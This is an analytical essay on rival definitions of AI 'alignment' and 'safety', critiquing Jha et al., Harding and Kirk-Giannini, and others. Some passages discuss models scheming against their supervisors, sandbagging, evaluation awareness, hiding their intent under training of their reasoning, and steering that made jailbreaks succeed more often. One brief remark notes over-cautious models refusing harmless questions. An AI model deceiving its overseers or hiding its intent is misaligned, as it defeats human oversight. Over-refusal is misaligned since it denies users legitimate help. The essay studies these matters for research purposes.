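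LaCroix's question of whether a system is aligned enough, for whom and at what cost gives people more guidance than the bare formula because it identifies what they need to find out. A hospital considering buying an assistant could ask whether it serves doctors, patients or administrators, how often it fails them, and who suffers when it does. The hospital would still have to decide whose interests come first when they conflict, and no definition broad enough for all the camps to accept could settle that.

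## Do the different conceptions of alignment conflict in practice?

Jha and colleagues argue that different conceptions of alignment conflict in realistic cases, because a change that brings an AI closer to one ideal of alignment can take it further from another. There would be no conflict if every change that made an assistant more useful to its operator also made it fairer to outsiders and easier to control, since each camp could then count the change as progress.

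### Three ideals

Under the first ideal, which Jha and colleagues call Task Reliability, an AI is aligned if it does what its developers or users want. The ideal applies to measurable behaviour on a particular task, such as following an instruction or describing a picture accurately. OpenAI used "aligned" in this sense for InstructGPT. Jha and colleagues add that a system is misaligned insofar as its outputs fall short of maximally competent ones in any respect. This is stricter, since a user may get exactly what she wanted from a translation that an expert could still improve.

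Under Social Judiciousness, an AI is misaligned if its outputs create, perpetuate or worsen undesirable social trends in the setting where people use it. A recommender system that maximises clicks may do what its designers intended and still fail this standard by making its users addicted or polarised. Some failures come from biased or unreliable training data, and others from powerful or malicious people who use a system for their own ends.

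Under Takeover Avoidance, an AI is misaligned if it optimises for undesirable effects in the real world. The worry is that a future system smarter than any human will pursue an objective that people would reject, and will hide this until they can no longer interfere. But the definition also covers AIs that aren't trying to take control. The assistant that wrote the landlord's letter, for example, was arguably optimising for an undesirable effect, the tenant's departure. Researchers who hold this ideal would presumably want to restrict the definition to objectives that threaten human control.

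### One change, two verdicts

The ideals come with different threat models, or accounts of where harm would come from and how people could prevent it. A takeover requires a very competent AI that can plan well enough to outwit people. Social harms can come from either competent or incompetent systems. A propagandist can use a highly persuasive model to do harm because it works well, whereas predictive policing software can harm people because it has learned shallow associations from biased records.

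The main example in the paper is hallucination, the tendency of language models to state falsehoods as fact. People who worry about misinformation will want developers to reduce it, as will people who just want correct answers. But Jha and colleagues point out that a researcher who fears a takeover may object because the change makes the AI more competent. A model that makes fewer errors may also be less often wrong about its own circumstances, such as who is supervising it and whether they are testing it. If it had a bad objective, it could then scheme against its supervisors more effectively.

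This objection assumes that the change improves the model's general competence, but some changes might not. For example, a developer could reduce hallucination by training a model to admit when it doesn't know something, without necessarily teaching it anything new about the world. The objection also assumes that the model has, or later acquires, an objective worth hiding. Reducing hallucination may also make the model easier to supervise, because people can oversee a model more easily if it doesn't make things up about its own work. Jha and his co-authors say only that reduced hallucination may be undesirable unless developers also take specific countermeasures. So the example shows how a conflict could arise, but not how often one does or how large it is.

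### What experiments have found

The paper ends with two questions for experimenters. The first is how often methods that reduce hallucination also increase abilities relevant to scheming. The second is whether models with better situational awareness (a grasp of their own context and role) are also more capable of sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on safety tests).

An earlier experiment is partly relevant to the first question. In *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025) found a direction in the internal activity of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, that made its answers less truthful. When they shifted the activity in the opposite direction, the model answered more questions correctly on TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy, but also complied with far more of the harmful requests in AdvBench and StrongReject, two standard collections.

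| Strength of push towards truth | Correct on TruthfulQA | Successful attacks, AdvBench | Successful attacks, StrongReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.4% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 15.6% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 20.2% | 27.9% | 40.9% |
| 5 | 26.1% | 74.8% | 66.5% |

Mahmoud and colleagues trace the conflict between reducing hallucination and refusing harmful requests to attention heads, components of the network that carry information between words. Some heads contributed to both hallucination and refusal, so weakening them affected both. The researchers report that fine-tuning the model while protecting the features involved in refusal preserved its refusals without increasing hallucination. At least part of the conflict therefore came from the method rather than the two goals.

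The experiment shows that a conflict can arise within one of the three ideals. Social Judiciousness covers both misinformation and malicious use, so a researcher who held only that ideal would still have had to choose between fewer falsehoods and more refusals. The experiment doesn't answer the question about scheming, since a model that helps a criminal on request isn't deceiving its supervisors.

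Several groups have studied something close to the second question: evaluation awareness, the ability to tell a test from real use. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) treats it as one part of situational awareness. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked 37 open models to classify transcripts as tests or real conversations, and 24 did better than chance. The best model scored 0.714 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.819 for humans in an earlier study.

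They also checked whether 35 of the models behaved differently when a harmful request was framed differently. On average, the models complied with 18.0 per cent of the original requests, 13.2 per cent when the prompt mentioned that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2 per cent when the prompt described the situation as real. Because compliance fell under both framings, the models may not have been behaving better just because they were being assessed. Perhaps both framings made the request seem more serious.

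Nayan and colleagues found that only one of 15 correlations among their measures of awareness and its effects was significant, and they conclude that evaluation awareness isn't a single trait. If so, researchers will need to split up the question of whether it increases sandbagging before they can answer it. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) had earlier reported that awareness grows with model size according to a power law, but Nayan and colleagues found only a shallow rise with size and a larger effect from training models to follow instructions. None of this work measures sandbagging directly, and most of the 37 models were small, so the second question is still open too.

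### Doing what people want and avoiding what they don't

Another source of conflict is the difference between positive alignment, which concerns the properties people want an AI to have, and negative alignment, which concerns the properties they don't want. Jha and colleagues concede that these look like the same thing in formal logic. Let D(a) mean that the AI performs act *a*, and W(a) that its developers want it to. They write:

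Positive: for every *a*, if D(a) then W(a).

Negative: for every *a*, if not W(a) then not D(a).

The two formulas are equivalent, but Jha and his co-authors argue that they differ in practice because people check different acts for each. It is fairly easy to check whether a model does well on a mathematics test, but nobody can list every way it might go wrong. They cite OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, reasoning models from 2025 that hallucinated more than the earlier GPT-4.5. A model that gets better at mathematics but hallucinates more has improved on positive alignment and worsened on negative alignment.

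They give away too much here, because their positive formula doesn't express what people usually want. An AI that never did anything would satisfy it. A better formula for "it does what we want" turns the first one round:

For every *a*, if W(a) then D(a).

Doing what developers want is different from avoiding what they don't want. A chatbot that refuses every request does nothing unwanted, but it also does nothing useful. One that carries out every request does what its developers want, along with much that they don't. The two aims can therefore conflict even if people check everything. For example, when developers make a model more cautious, it can start refusing harmless questions.

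Task Reliability is a positive ideal and the other two are mostly negative, which helps explain why a success for one can be a failure for another. Suppose developers train a reasoning model so that its written reasoning never looks objectionable, and they get the text they asked for. Jha and colleagues cite a 2025 warning by OpenAI researchers that such training can lead a model to hide its intent, which makes a takeover harder to detect in advance. This is a better example of conflict than hallucination because the harm comes directly from the training that produced the improvement and doesn't depend on the model becoming more capable in general.

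### Does conflict rule out a single ideal?

Jha and colleagues infer from such cases that there "cannot be any single ideal which unifies them", but this doesn't follow. A drug can help the heart and harm the kidneys, yet health is still one concept, and doctors ask whether the patient will be healthier overall if she takes it.

Their comparison with "red all over" and "green all over" is also stronger than their examples support, because an AI could in principle state no falsehoods, worsen no social trend and have no wish to take control. They have shown only that some routes towards one ideal lead away from another. They acknowledge in a footnote that the ideals need not formally contradict each other.

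A combined ideal is easy to write down. Let T, S and C be a system's scores for Task Reliability, Social Judiciousness and Takeover Avoidance, and let each weight *w* express how much that score matters:

overall alignment = w₁T + w₂S + w₃C.

If reducing hallucination raised S by 3 and lowered C by 1, without affecting T, overall alignment would rise whenever 3w₂ exceeded w₃. The formula unifies the three ideals even though they conflict in this case.

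Jha and his co-authors could reply that people disagree about the weights. Someone who thinks human survival is at stake might make w₃ very large, while someone who thinks takeover is unrealistic would set it close to zero. The first person might instead refuse any loss on C, whatever the gain elsewhere, and no ordinary weight would express that view. Both could accept the formula and still disagree about almost every hard case.

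This is a good reply, but it supports a more modest conclusion than theirs. People also disagree about how to weigh a longer life against a more comfortable one, so they have rival conceptions of health, but they still share one concept. Trade-offs in health are easier to settle because the same patient usually experiences both the benefit and the harm, so doctors can let her decide. When a company reduces hallucination, its users get better answers, but everyone would bear any added risk of a takeover, and nobody is in a position to weigh the two on behalf of everyone affected.

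### Banning the word

How much of the disagreement would be left if people stopped using the word "alignment"? It matters because, as Cohnitz (2020), in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*, observes, if a dispute is merely verbal then the right response seems to be to declare it over. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes*, gives a more careful version of the rough test that replaces "aligned" with longer phrases. It has three steps:

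1. Ban the disputed term.
2. Look for a sentence without it that the parties still disagree about, where this disagreement is part of the original one.
3. If there is such a sentence, the dispute was not wholly verbal. If there is none, it probably was.

Roughly, one disagreement is part of another if settling the first would lead reasonable people to settle the second. When two people define a word differently, Chalmers suggests replacing it with numbered versions. If one says that freedom is the ability to do what one wants, and the other that it is the ability to be the ultimate origin of one's choices, they can call these freedom₁ and freedom₂. They may then find that they disagree about which is necessary for moral responsibility, or that they disagree only about which to call "freedom".

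The same can be done for alignment. Imagine that a product developer, a misinformation researcher and a takeover researcher are arguing about an update that makes a model hallucinate less. They agree to say "reliable", "socially harmless" and "not seeking control" instead of "aligned". They can now agree that the update makes the model more reliable. They may still disagree about several questions of fact:

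- Does the update make the model better at deceiving its supervisors?
- How likely is it that some future AI will try to take control, and how soon?
- How much damage do a chatbot's false statements do at present?

They may also disagree about values. One might accept more harm to people now to slightly reduce the chance of a catastrophe, while another might not. They might also differ over whether a company may decide which values its model promotes, even if it chooses good ones. The three should therefore stop using "aligned" but keep using "ought", because Chalmers warns that people can lose the words to state a moral dispute if they ban its basic moral terms, and that this wouldn't make the dispute verbal.

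Another disagreement concerns what counts as good evidence. People who study AI takeover reason about systems that nobody has built, and critics call this speculative. Jha and colleagues reply that predicting the social effects of a new product is also speculative, so the difference is one of degree.

Jha and his co-authors treat the takeover question as factual. They argue that almost nobody wants an AI takeover, so researchers who prefer another ideal must think a takeover implausible. But someone could think a takeover fairly likely and still work on discrimination, because she thinks she can do more good there or that people suffering now have a stronger claim on her help. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) describes a common complaint that attention to existential risk diverts money and talent from harms that marginalised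 people already suffer. Those who make this complaint usually think the risk is small, but they also think it would be unjust to make people wait for help with these harms.

Even if the three agreed on all these questions, including whether to release the update, the takeover researcher could still deny that reducing hallucination is *alignment* work, and the developer could still insist that it is. By Chalmers's test, the argument about whether the update makes the model "more aligned" is partly verbal, while the argument about whether to release it is not. *The Problem With the Word ‘Alignment’* describes a real dispute that is also partly verbal. Many mainstream researchers count gradual improvements in reliability as alignment work, while people worried about existential risk dismiss these improvements as ordinary product development with a flattering name. The essay recommends that both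 sides state how they think progress on reliability affects the chance of a takeover, which would turn much of the dispute into a question of fact.

Chalmers thinks some verbal disputes matter. Whether an act counts as "torture" may be a verbal question, but the answer can change how a community treats the act. The word "aligned" has some of the same influence when companies use it to reassure customers and researchers use it in grant applications.

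### Two communities that seldom write together

If the ideals conflict, one might expect the people who hold them to work apart. Roytburg and Miller tested this by measuring co-authorship. Jha and colleagues incorrectly describe the result as a pattern in citations.

Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at 12 conferences on machine learning, language processing, and AI ethics or safety. They searched these for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to discard irrelevant papers, which left 6,442. They classified a paper as pure safety or pure ethics if it matched only one set of keywords, and as mixed if it matched both. About 45 per cent were pure safety, 46 per cent pure ethics and 9 per cent mixed. They then linked co-authors in a network of the 4,564 people who had written at least two of the papers.

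The study's main finding is that 83.1 per cent of collaborations were between authors of the same kind, either safety or ethics researchers. The figure was 73.5 per cent for safety researchers alone and 68.2 per cent for ethics researchers. The separation was greater than in versions of the network with shuffled labels or random rewiring.

The headline figure should be read with caution because 51 per cent of the authors in the network had mixed records. The three percentages fit together exactly if there are only two kinds of author. For every collaboration between the groups, there would then be about 2.8 within safety and 2.1 within ethics, and 4.9 out of 5.9 is 83.1 per cent. So Roytburg and Miller seem either to have left out the mixed authors or to have assigned each of them to one side. If they left them out, the figure excludes about half of the researchers, including those most likely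 to connect the two fields.

Their other results suggest a milder separation. Chains of at most five collaborations connected 16.9 per cent of pairs with one author from each field, compared with the 21.5 per cent they expected by chance. But such chains connected only 15.0 per cent of pairs within ethics, so an ethics researcher was slightly more likely to be linked this way to a given safety researcher than to another ethics researcher. With chains of up to seven collaborations, the gap between the fields was no longer statistically significant.

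The study also relies on a rough match between research fields and ideals. Jha and his co-authors take "safety" to mean Takeover Avoidance and "ethics" to mean Social Judiciousness. But the safety keywords include "jailbreaking", "human feedback" and "AI robustness", so a paper on making chatbots more dependable could count as pure safety even if its authors never thought about takeover.

Even complete data on who works with whom wouldn't show that researchers' aims conflict. Heart and kidney specialists probably write most of their papers separately, yet they agree on what health is. Roytburg and Miller themselves think the barriers are more social and institutional than intellectual, and they propose shared tests, such as one that requires a model to resist jailbreaking and treat different groups fairly at once. Jha and colleagues call such plans for unification premature because co-authorship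 can't reveal whether the ideals are compatible. They are right about the evidence, but a shared test would be a good way to find out. If models that improved on one half of the test kept getting worse on the other, researchers would have measured evidence of a conflict, which the debate currently lacks.

### Do the ideals mostly converge?

A more modest critic could accept all the examples of conflict but call them exceptions, since most work on one ideal may help the others or at least do them no harm. Jha and colleagues find this more plausible than the claim that a single ideal covers everything, and they give some evidence for it. Filtering dangerous or biased material out of training data can reduce both social harms and the risk of takeover, with little loss of the abilities users care about. Outside evaluations of models could also serve several ideals.

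They reply that even evaluations can go wrong when people don't say which ideal they have in mind. For example, a regulator who cares about discrimination might order an audit and receive a report on whether the model can copy itself to other computers. They also think anyone who claims that the ideals broadly agree should give an argument for it, and they haven't found one in the published literature.

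The audit example shows a different problem from the one it was meant to prove. Auditing a model for bias doesn't make it more likely to seize power. The regulator has wasted money and may feel falsely reassured, but she could solve the problem by ordering both audits. Any two worthwhile projects compete for limited money and attention, so this competition is much weaker evidence of incompatible ideals than the case of a model that learns to hide its intent.

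One convincing example is enough to show that the ideals *sometimes* conflict, and the research on written reasoning comes close to providing one. To show that conflict is either common or rare, somebody would have to take a broad sample of the methods developers use and measure how each affects all three ideals. Until then, the sensible course is to check each method for side effects without assuming that they will be serious or trivial.

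### Qualified terms

Jha and colleagues recommend that researchers say what they are aligning and what they are aligning it to, and that they use narrower terms for what they measure. For example, researchers who fear a takeover by a superhuman AI can't experiment on one, so they study present models as stand-ins. Jha and colleagues suggest calling the subject of this work "preference alignment", where a system is aligned if it has states resembling preferences and those preferences are desirable by some stated standard. Researchers who share the fear can then ask whether success with present models is evidence about future ones, and critics can ask whether a language model has preferences at all without having to argue about whether AI will cause a catastrophe.

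This is good advice for research papers, because it takes almost no effort and removes the part of the dispute that is only about words. It also makes the remaining questions easier to test, since researchers can measure false statements and successful deception separately, whereas no experiment could show whether reducing hallucination helps or harms "alignment". Conference organisers could use the same distinctions to send papers to reviewers who know the relevant field, which is another of their proposals.

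Qualified terms need not replace the general term "alignment". In a discussion of *The Problem With the Word 'Alignment'*, one reader compared the word to "ethics", which covers everything from rules for organ donation to whether moral claims can be true. It is still useful to know that someone works on ethics, as long as nobody infers from this which problem she has solved.

People can still disagree about the narrower terms, however. "Desirable by some stated standard" doesn't specify which standard, so two researchers could both report progress on preference alignment while training models to prefer opposite things. A company also has little reason to tell its customers that a model is "task-reliable" when "aligned" sounds better and implies more. Researchers can adopt the new vocabulary on their own, but it will probably spread outside research only if customers or regulators start asking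 what a model is aligned with.

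## Should AI safety mean preventing every kind of harm from AI?

Jha and colleagues want researchers to divide "alignment" into narrower terms. Harding and Kirk-Giannini, by contrast, want "safety" to be one broad term for all research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, from unfair loan decisions to the end of civilisation.

Some politicians already use "AI safety" in this broad sense. *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”* (Chen, 2023) reports that US Vice President Kamala Harris called for action on "the full spectrum of AI risk" in November 2023, during the British government's AI Safety Summit. She included threats to humanity as a whole and to individuals, communities and institutions. A politician can use a broad meaning in a speech without defending it, but a definition that funders and conference organisers use to decide what belongs to a field needs an argument.

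### Judging a concept by its purposes

Harding and Kirk-Giannini use conceptual engineering. They ask what people need a concept of AI safety for, then look for the definition that best meets that need.

Sometimes people need a concept to explain things. In 1998 Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that a person's mental states can extend outside her brain, for example into a notebook that she relies on as other people rely on memory. They thought that a concept of belief that included such notes would explain her behaviour better, even though most people wouldn't call a note a belief. The philosopher Herman Cappelen treats their argument as an early model of conceptual engineering.

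People may also need a concept for a practical goal. Sally Haslanger developed a version of the method for this, called ameliorative inquiry, which feminist philosophers have applied to gender and sexual orientation. Someone using it first works out which purposes the concept should ideally serve, then rebuilds the concept to serve them.

Before changing a concept, we need to know which concept people are using. Suppose the members of a hiring committee sincerely say that they choose candidates on merit, but over ten years they have nearly always chosen graduates of two universities. Merit is their manifest concept of a good candidate, and a degree from one of those universities is their operative one. Rewriting the committee's mission statement would achieve nothing, because merit is already the stated criterion. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think the field of AI safety is in a similar position.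 Its members already say that they want to prevent harm from AI, so the task is to get them to act on it.

Most of the evidence for this gap comes from how people describe the field. Wikipedia's article on AI safety defines it as preventing accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences, then adds that the field is particularly concerned with existential risks. In a 2021 research agenda, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues write about making machine learning more beneficial, "with emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks". The AI Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss technical work, says it exists mainly because powerful misaligned AI may be the greatest risk civilisation has faced.

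These descriptions show what is emphasized more clearly than what is excluded. A hospital can be particularly concerned with heart disease and still accept that broken legs are a medical matter. Better evidence of exclusion would come from decisions, such as which papers a safety conference rejects as off-topic or which grants a safety funder refuses to consider.

Kirk-Giannini's own work shows that someone can hold the broad definition and still focus on the customary topics. The review article *Artificial Intelligence* (D'Alessandro and Kirk‐Giannini 2025) defines the field as work on mitigating harms caused by AI systems. It covers topics that researchers have long treated as central, including instilling values in AI, supervising systems more capable than their designers, and interpreting how models work. But the article concentrates on topics to which philosophers can contribute most,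 so the omission of a topic doesn't show that D'Alessandro and Kirk‐Giannini consider it marginal.

### The Safety Conception and its rivals

Harding and Kirk-Giannini define AI safety to include any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. They call this definition the Safety Conception and compare it with two rival definitions.

On the Catastrophic Conception, AI safety deals only or mainly with catastrophic harm from future systems. On the Engineering Conception, it is a branch of safety engineering, and a project belongs to it to the extent that it applies that discipline's methods, such as identifying hazards and estimating their likelihood. The methods are essential to this view because if safety engineering contributed only the aim of preventing harm, the Engineering Conception would be the same as the Safety Conception.

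The three definitions classify some familiar kinds of research differently:

| Research project | Safety | Catastrophic | Engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reducing bias in hiring software | Yes | No | Yes, if it uses engineering methods |
| Arguing that advanced AI agents would have reasons to seek power | Yes | Yes | No |
| Making present models resist hostile inputs | Yes | Only if it helps with future catastrophes | Yes |
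| Asking who has the right to govern by AI | No | No | No |

Harding and Kirk-Giannini then say that a concept of AI safety should explain why the field's typical research programmes belong together and help reduce the harm that AI systems cause. They argue that the Safety Conception does both better than its rivals.

### Explaining what the field has in common

Under the Safety Conception, a philosophical argument about power-seeking belongs in the same field as software that detects unusual inputs because both aim to prevent harm from AI. The Engineering Conception has to leave out the philosophical argument, along with proposals to license large training runs, because neither uses an engineer's methods.

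The Catastrophic Conception fits poorly with technical AI safety research, which consists mostly of experiments on present models and uses methods that don't depend on the size of the harm. Language models write both hate speech and instructions for making bombs because their training data contained both. Some catastrophes that researchers fear, such as the permanent loss of democracy, are larger versions of problems that other researchers already study. Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that a definition separating catastrophes from smaller harms would hide these connections.

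They are right about the connections, but shared causes and methods don't always make one field. Cancer specialists and plant scientists both study how cells divide, yet few people would call the boundary between oncology and botany arbitrary. A defender of the Catastrophic Conception could say that the aim of preventing catastrophes unites the field, and that its members borrow whatever methods they need.

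Harding and Kirk-Giannini also claim that no *broader* conception could do better, because it would include projects that don't aim to prevent harm, and it is hard to see what all the projects would then have in common. But "research that aims to make AI go well for people" has a single purpose, even though it would include both work on preventing harm and work on new forms of political representation. "Medicine" similarly covers both curing disease and helping healthy people stay fit. If that field seems too large to be useful, that is a practical objection, which someone could also raise against the Safety Conception.

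### Does the broad definition reduce harm?

For the second purpose, Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three research communities, each organised around a different conception. The first funds the projects it expects to prevent the most harm, and sends governments the experts who know the most about preventing harm. The second does the same but considers only catastrophes from future systems. The third considers any harm but only engineering methods. The second and third communities ignore some projects and experts from the start, so they will probably prevent less harm than the first. Harding and Kirk-Giannini extend this argument to any other way of choosing priorities.

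Put like that, the claim comes close to being true by definition. Let P be all the projects that a community could fund and let C be the ones that concern catastrophes. Let H(S) be the harm that a set of projects S would prevent on average. With the same budget,

the highest H(S) for S chosen from P ≥ the highest H(S) for S chosen from C,

because the first community can choose everything that the second can, and more besides. The inequality holds whatever C contains. It would show equally well that doctors should abolish cardiology, since a community that ranks all medical research by its benefit to health can't do worse than one that only looks at hearts. Yet nobody concludes that "cardiology" should mean medicine.

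The inequality also assumes that the first community ranks its projects correctly. Real funders have to guess, and using "AI safety" in the broad sense doesn't make their guesses better. The argument therefore depends on whether people who adopted the Safety Conception would choose better projects than they do now. Harding and Kirk-Giannini accept that a concept affects harm only indirectly, through decisions about research and policy, and they offer three reasons to expect better decisions.

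Researchers can do and check technical work more easily on systems that exist. Under the Catastrophic Conception, though, someone who experiments on a present model must add that the results will carry over to future ones. Two papers could then report similar experiments, and only the one that mentioned future catastrophes would count as safety research. Harding and Kirk-Giannini call this gatekeeping. Their own definition, the Safety Conception, excludes less work, but it also depends on what a project is for. If one researcher studies how a network represents grammar out of curiosity, and another runs the same experiment to make models easier to inspect, only the second is doing AI safety.

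They also think that researchers with wider knowledge of society would have new ideas about every kind of risk, including catastrophic ones. That is plausible, but they give no example of a catastrophe that such an idea would have helped prevent.

Their remaining reason is that companies could talk about distant catastrophes while resisting effective rules. But companies could use the broad definition in the same way. A company could announce that its chatbot has become less rude, call this progress on safety, and say nothing about whether the model can help someone make a weapon.

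### Would catastrophes lose priority?

Someone who fears extinction may worry that the broad definition would draw money and attention away from preventing it. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that work on catastrophes would lose its automatic priority in their preferred community, but would still come first if it prevented more harm than other work. They suspect that it doesn't, in which case always putting it first would make the community less safe.

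This is a fair reply if people can compare the projects on their merits, but small differences in judgement can reverse the ranking. Suppose one project would lower the chance of human extinction by one in ten million, and another would certainly prevent 500 deaths from bad medical advice. With about eight billion people alive, the first would prevent 800 deaths on average, so it ranks higher. If its real effect is one in a hundred million, it would prevent only 80 and rank lower. Nobody can estimate such tiny changes to within a factor of ten. People who also count future generations would value the first project vastly more, and people who distrust calculations with tiny probabilities might ignore it.

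Both sides can therefore accept the rule "fund whatever prevents the most harm" and fund entirely different work. A funder who trusts nobody's estimates might reasonably set aside a share of the money for each kind of risk. This would give catastrophic risk some automatic priority, which the Safety Conception was supposed to remove, but it might still prevent more harm than relying on a bad ranking.

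### What counts as harm

In a footnote, Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that work on AI safety largely assumes that certain outcomes are harmful and that people can measure whether they occur. Normative work that challenges these assumptions often falls outside the field. This makes the field easier to describe, but a dispute over what "safety" means can then become one over what "harm" means.

In early 2024, for example, after Google's Gemini model produced pictures of America's founding fathers as Black, people argued about whether the ethnic mix of AI images had anything to do with safety. Mike Solana, a vice president at the investment firm Founders Fund, called the confusion of such matters with existential risk "totally absurd" in an interview for Albergotti (2024), *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*. Other people regard images that leave out or stereotype a group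 as a representational harm, one of the categories that Harding and Kirk-Giannini take from earlier research. Adopting the Safety Conception wouldn't have ended the argument, because someone who denied that such images harm anyone could accept that conception and still exclude them from AI safety.

Harm is also hard to define. If harming someone means leaving her worse off than she would otherwise have been, an accurate hiring program harms every applicant it rejects in favour of a better one. If only wrongful losses count, the definition depends on what people owe one another, and moral philosophers disagree about that. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would then be relying on work outside AI safety to decide what belongs in it. They could reply that doctors manage without an agreed definition of health, but doctors mostly agree about which conditions to treat, while the people arguing over AI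 safety often disagree about which harms the field should try to prevent.

Leaving "harm" open also makes the definition more durable. Harding and Kirk-Giannini seem to want a lasting definition, since they argue that any narrower or broader conception would do worse. But they chose the Safety Conception for two stated purposes, so anyone with different purposes could reasonably revise it. Even if everyone kept the wording, the field would grow or shrink as people changed their minds about what is harmful.

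### Power and legitimacy

Some important questions about AI aren't about harm. Harding and Kirk-Giannini give examples to show that their definition isn't so broad as to be trivial: questions about power and legitimacy, justice for people whom AI has already harmed, and the value of being able to understand a decision even if understanding it prevents no harm.

A city might hand its decisions about housing benefit to a company's AI system that makes fewer mistakes than the officials did, without any resident losing money. Residents could still object that no one they elected can explain or overrule its decisions. Under the Safety Conception, research on whether the city had the right to give this power away is not AI safety research. Harding and Kirk-Giannini do include research on the private concentration of power in the field, but presumably because of the damage such power can do, whereas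 these residents could consider the arrangement illegitimate even if it did no damage.

A definition of safety need not include everything that matters, so this isn't a defect. It becomes a problem if "safety" is the only word policymakers have. Chen observes that Harris's speech paid attention to present harms but still firmly anchored policymaking to "safe AI". If a law required only that AI be safe, the residents would have no grounds for complaint, however many harms the law covered. Broadening the word also makes it easier to overlook what it still leaves out.

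### The case for a narrower word

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who began writing about Friendly AI in 2001, thinks it is a mistake to use one name for all these problems. He told Albergotti that people need different names for the project of keeping AI from killing everyone and the project of making banks' AI systems lend fairly. He said that extinction and bias are different risks and that "it is usually wiser to think about different problems differently".

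Anthony Aguirre, the executive director of the Future of Life Institute, similarly advised people worried about deepfakes to talk about deepfakes, and people worried about freely downloadable models to talk about those. A general label can hide such priorities. If a company says it has doubled its spending on AI safety, a reader can't tell whether it hired people to study biological weapons or to moderate offensive jokes.

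A broad definition of AI safety also raises a political worry. An attendee at a meeting of a committee that advises the White House on AI told Albergotti that the broad sense combines contested matters such as content moderation with uncontested ones such as preventing bioweapons. Voters who dislike the first may then turn against the second. Yudkowsky guessed that some bias researchers were broadening the word to kill off efforts to prevent extinction, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini's proposal shows that people can have other reasons for wanting a broad definition.

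Alondra Nelson, who led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, rejected the idea that anyone was broadening the word. She said university researchers and companies' trust and safety teams had used it broadly from the start, and that the British government had tried to narrow it to technical problems with advanced AI. Her account conflicts with Albergotti's, in which the people using the term for a decade were mostly a small group worried about catastrophes. Even if she is right about the history, that wouldn't show which meaning is more useful now.

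Albergotti argues that no single agency or profession can deal with every effect of AI, so one term shouldn't cover them all. But one term can cover problems that governments assign to different people, as "health" covers surgery, clean water and mental illness. The same reply partly works against Yudkowsky, because people can think differently about different problems while using a general word for all of them, as long as they also have specific words.

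Krueger recalls in *Alignment and safety, part one* that people used to talk about "short-term" and "long-term" safety. These terms implied that any threat to human survival was far away, which he never thought was right. They also grouped fairness research with work on preventing car crashes, although the two fields had almost nothing in common. Some researchers now use the term "existential safety", which avoids both problems because it refers to the type of harm rather than when it might happen.

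Adopting that term wouldn't satisfy Harding and Kirk-Giannini, who say their arguments apply to any attempt to create a separate discipline for existential risk, whatever its name. They want research on social and catastrophic harms to appear at the same conferences, and they want companies to stop having separate "ethics" and "safety" teams. Yudkowsky wants people to treat the problems separately. The two sides could therefore agree on every label and still disagree about how to organise the work.

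Yudkowsky's proposal has an advantage for people who want a lasting definition, because whether an AI has killed everyone doesn't depend on anyone's theory of harm. But he was naming a project, and his advice doesn't cover what makes a medical chatbot or a delivery robot safe. Aguirre seemed to expect the meaning of "safety" to change. He guessed that the word had reached its broadest use and that people would soon start adding other adjectives.

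### Leaving out deliberate harm

Someone could also narrow "safety" by the cause of a harm rather than its size. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* reserves "safety" for unintended harm and uses "security" for deliberate attacks. It supports this distinction with an analogy to sending a message. To detect errors caused by noise on the line, the sender can attach a checksum, a short number calculated from the text, which the receiver recalculates to see whether anything changed. A checksum doesn't stop an intelligent attacker, who can alter the message and calculate a new checksum to match. For that, the sender needs a code that depends on a secret key. On this view, accidents and attacks should have separate names because they require different defenses.

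The article presents this as a precise boundary between two areas of research, so of all the proposals it looks most like a final definition. It works well for a car that crashes because of a software fault or because somebody hacked it. It is harder to apply to a fraudster who asks a chatbot for a convincing letter to pensioners and gets one. He intended the harm, so it isn't a failure of safety. But if the chatbot has no safeguards, he hasn't broken into anything or tricked it, so it is hard to call this an attack on the system. His case seems to fall outside both safety and security, although many cases of misuse do lie where the two meet, as the article says.

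### Acceptable risk

Safety engineers define safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. This definition does not cover every kind of harm, and it does not require preventing harm completely. People who apply it have to estimate the risk and then decide whether to accept it.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) distinguishes a hazard, which is a potential source of harm, from risk, which combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be. A tank of chlorine is a hazard anywhere, but the risk is greater beside a school than in a desert. This distinction matters for the Catastrophic Conception, under which some researchers consider only outcomes with thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a badly specified goal becomes a hazard only when it can do that much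 harm. By their definitions, it is a hazard however much harm it could do, and the severity of that harm affects the risk.

Engineers first try to eliminate a hazard. If they can't, they make the harm less likely or less severe. The risk that remains is called residual risk, and someone has to decide whether to accept it. For example, every nuclear plant has some risk of a radioactive spill because it can't run without radioactive material.

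Feakins and colleagues show how this might work for a language model that could help someone build a chemical or biological weapon. The developer can't remove all the relevant science from an enormous set of training data, so the hazard remains. Training the model on human preferences reduces the risk but doesn't work perfectly, so the developer adds another safeguard. Preference training can also make a model more sycophantic, meaning it tells people what they want to hear. The developer may decide to accept the risk of sycophancy in order to reduce the risk of weapons misuse.

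People cannot make that decision by measurement alone. Fearnley and Habli say there is no universal standard of acceptable risk and that the judgement depends partly on values. A common British rule is that a risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning the person responsible must keep reducing it until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

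Extinction causes a difficulty here. Suppose risk is probability times severity:

R = p × s.

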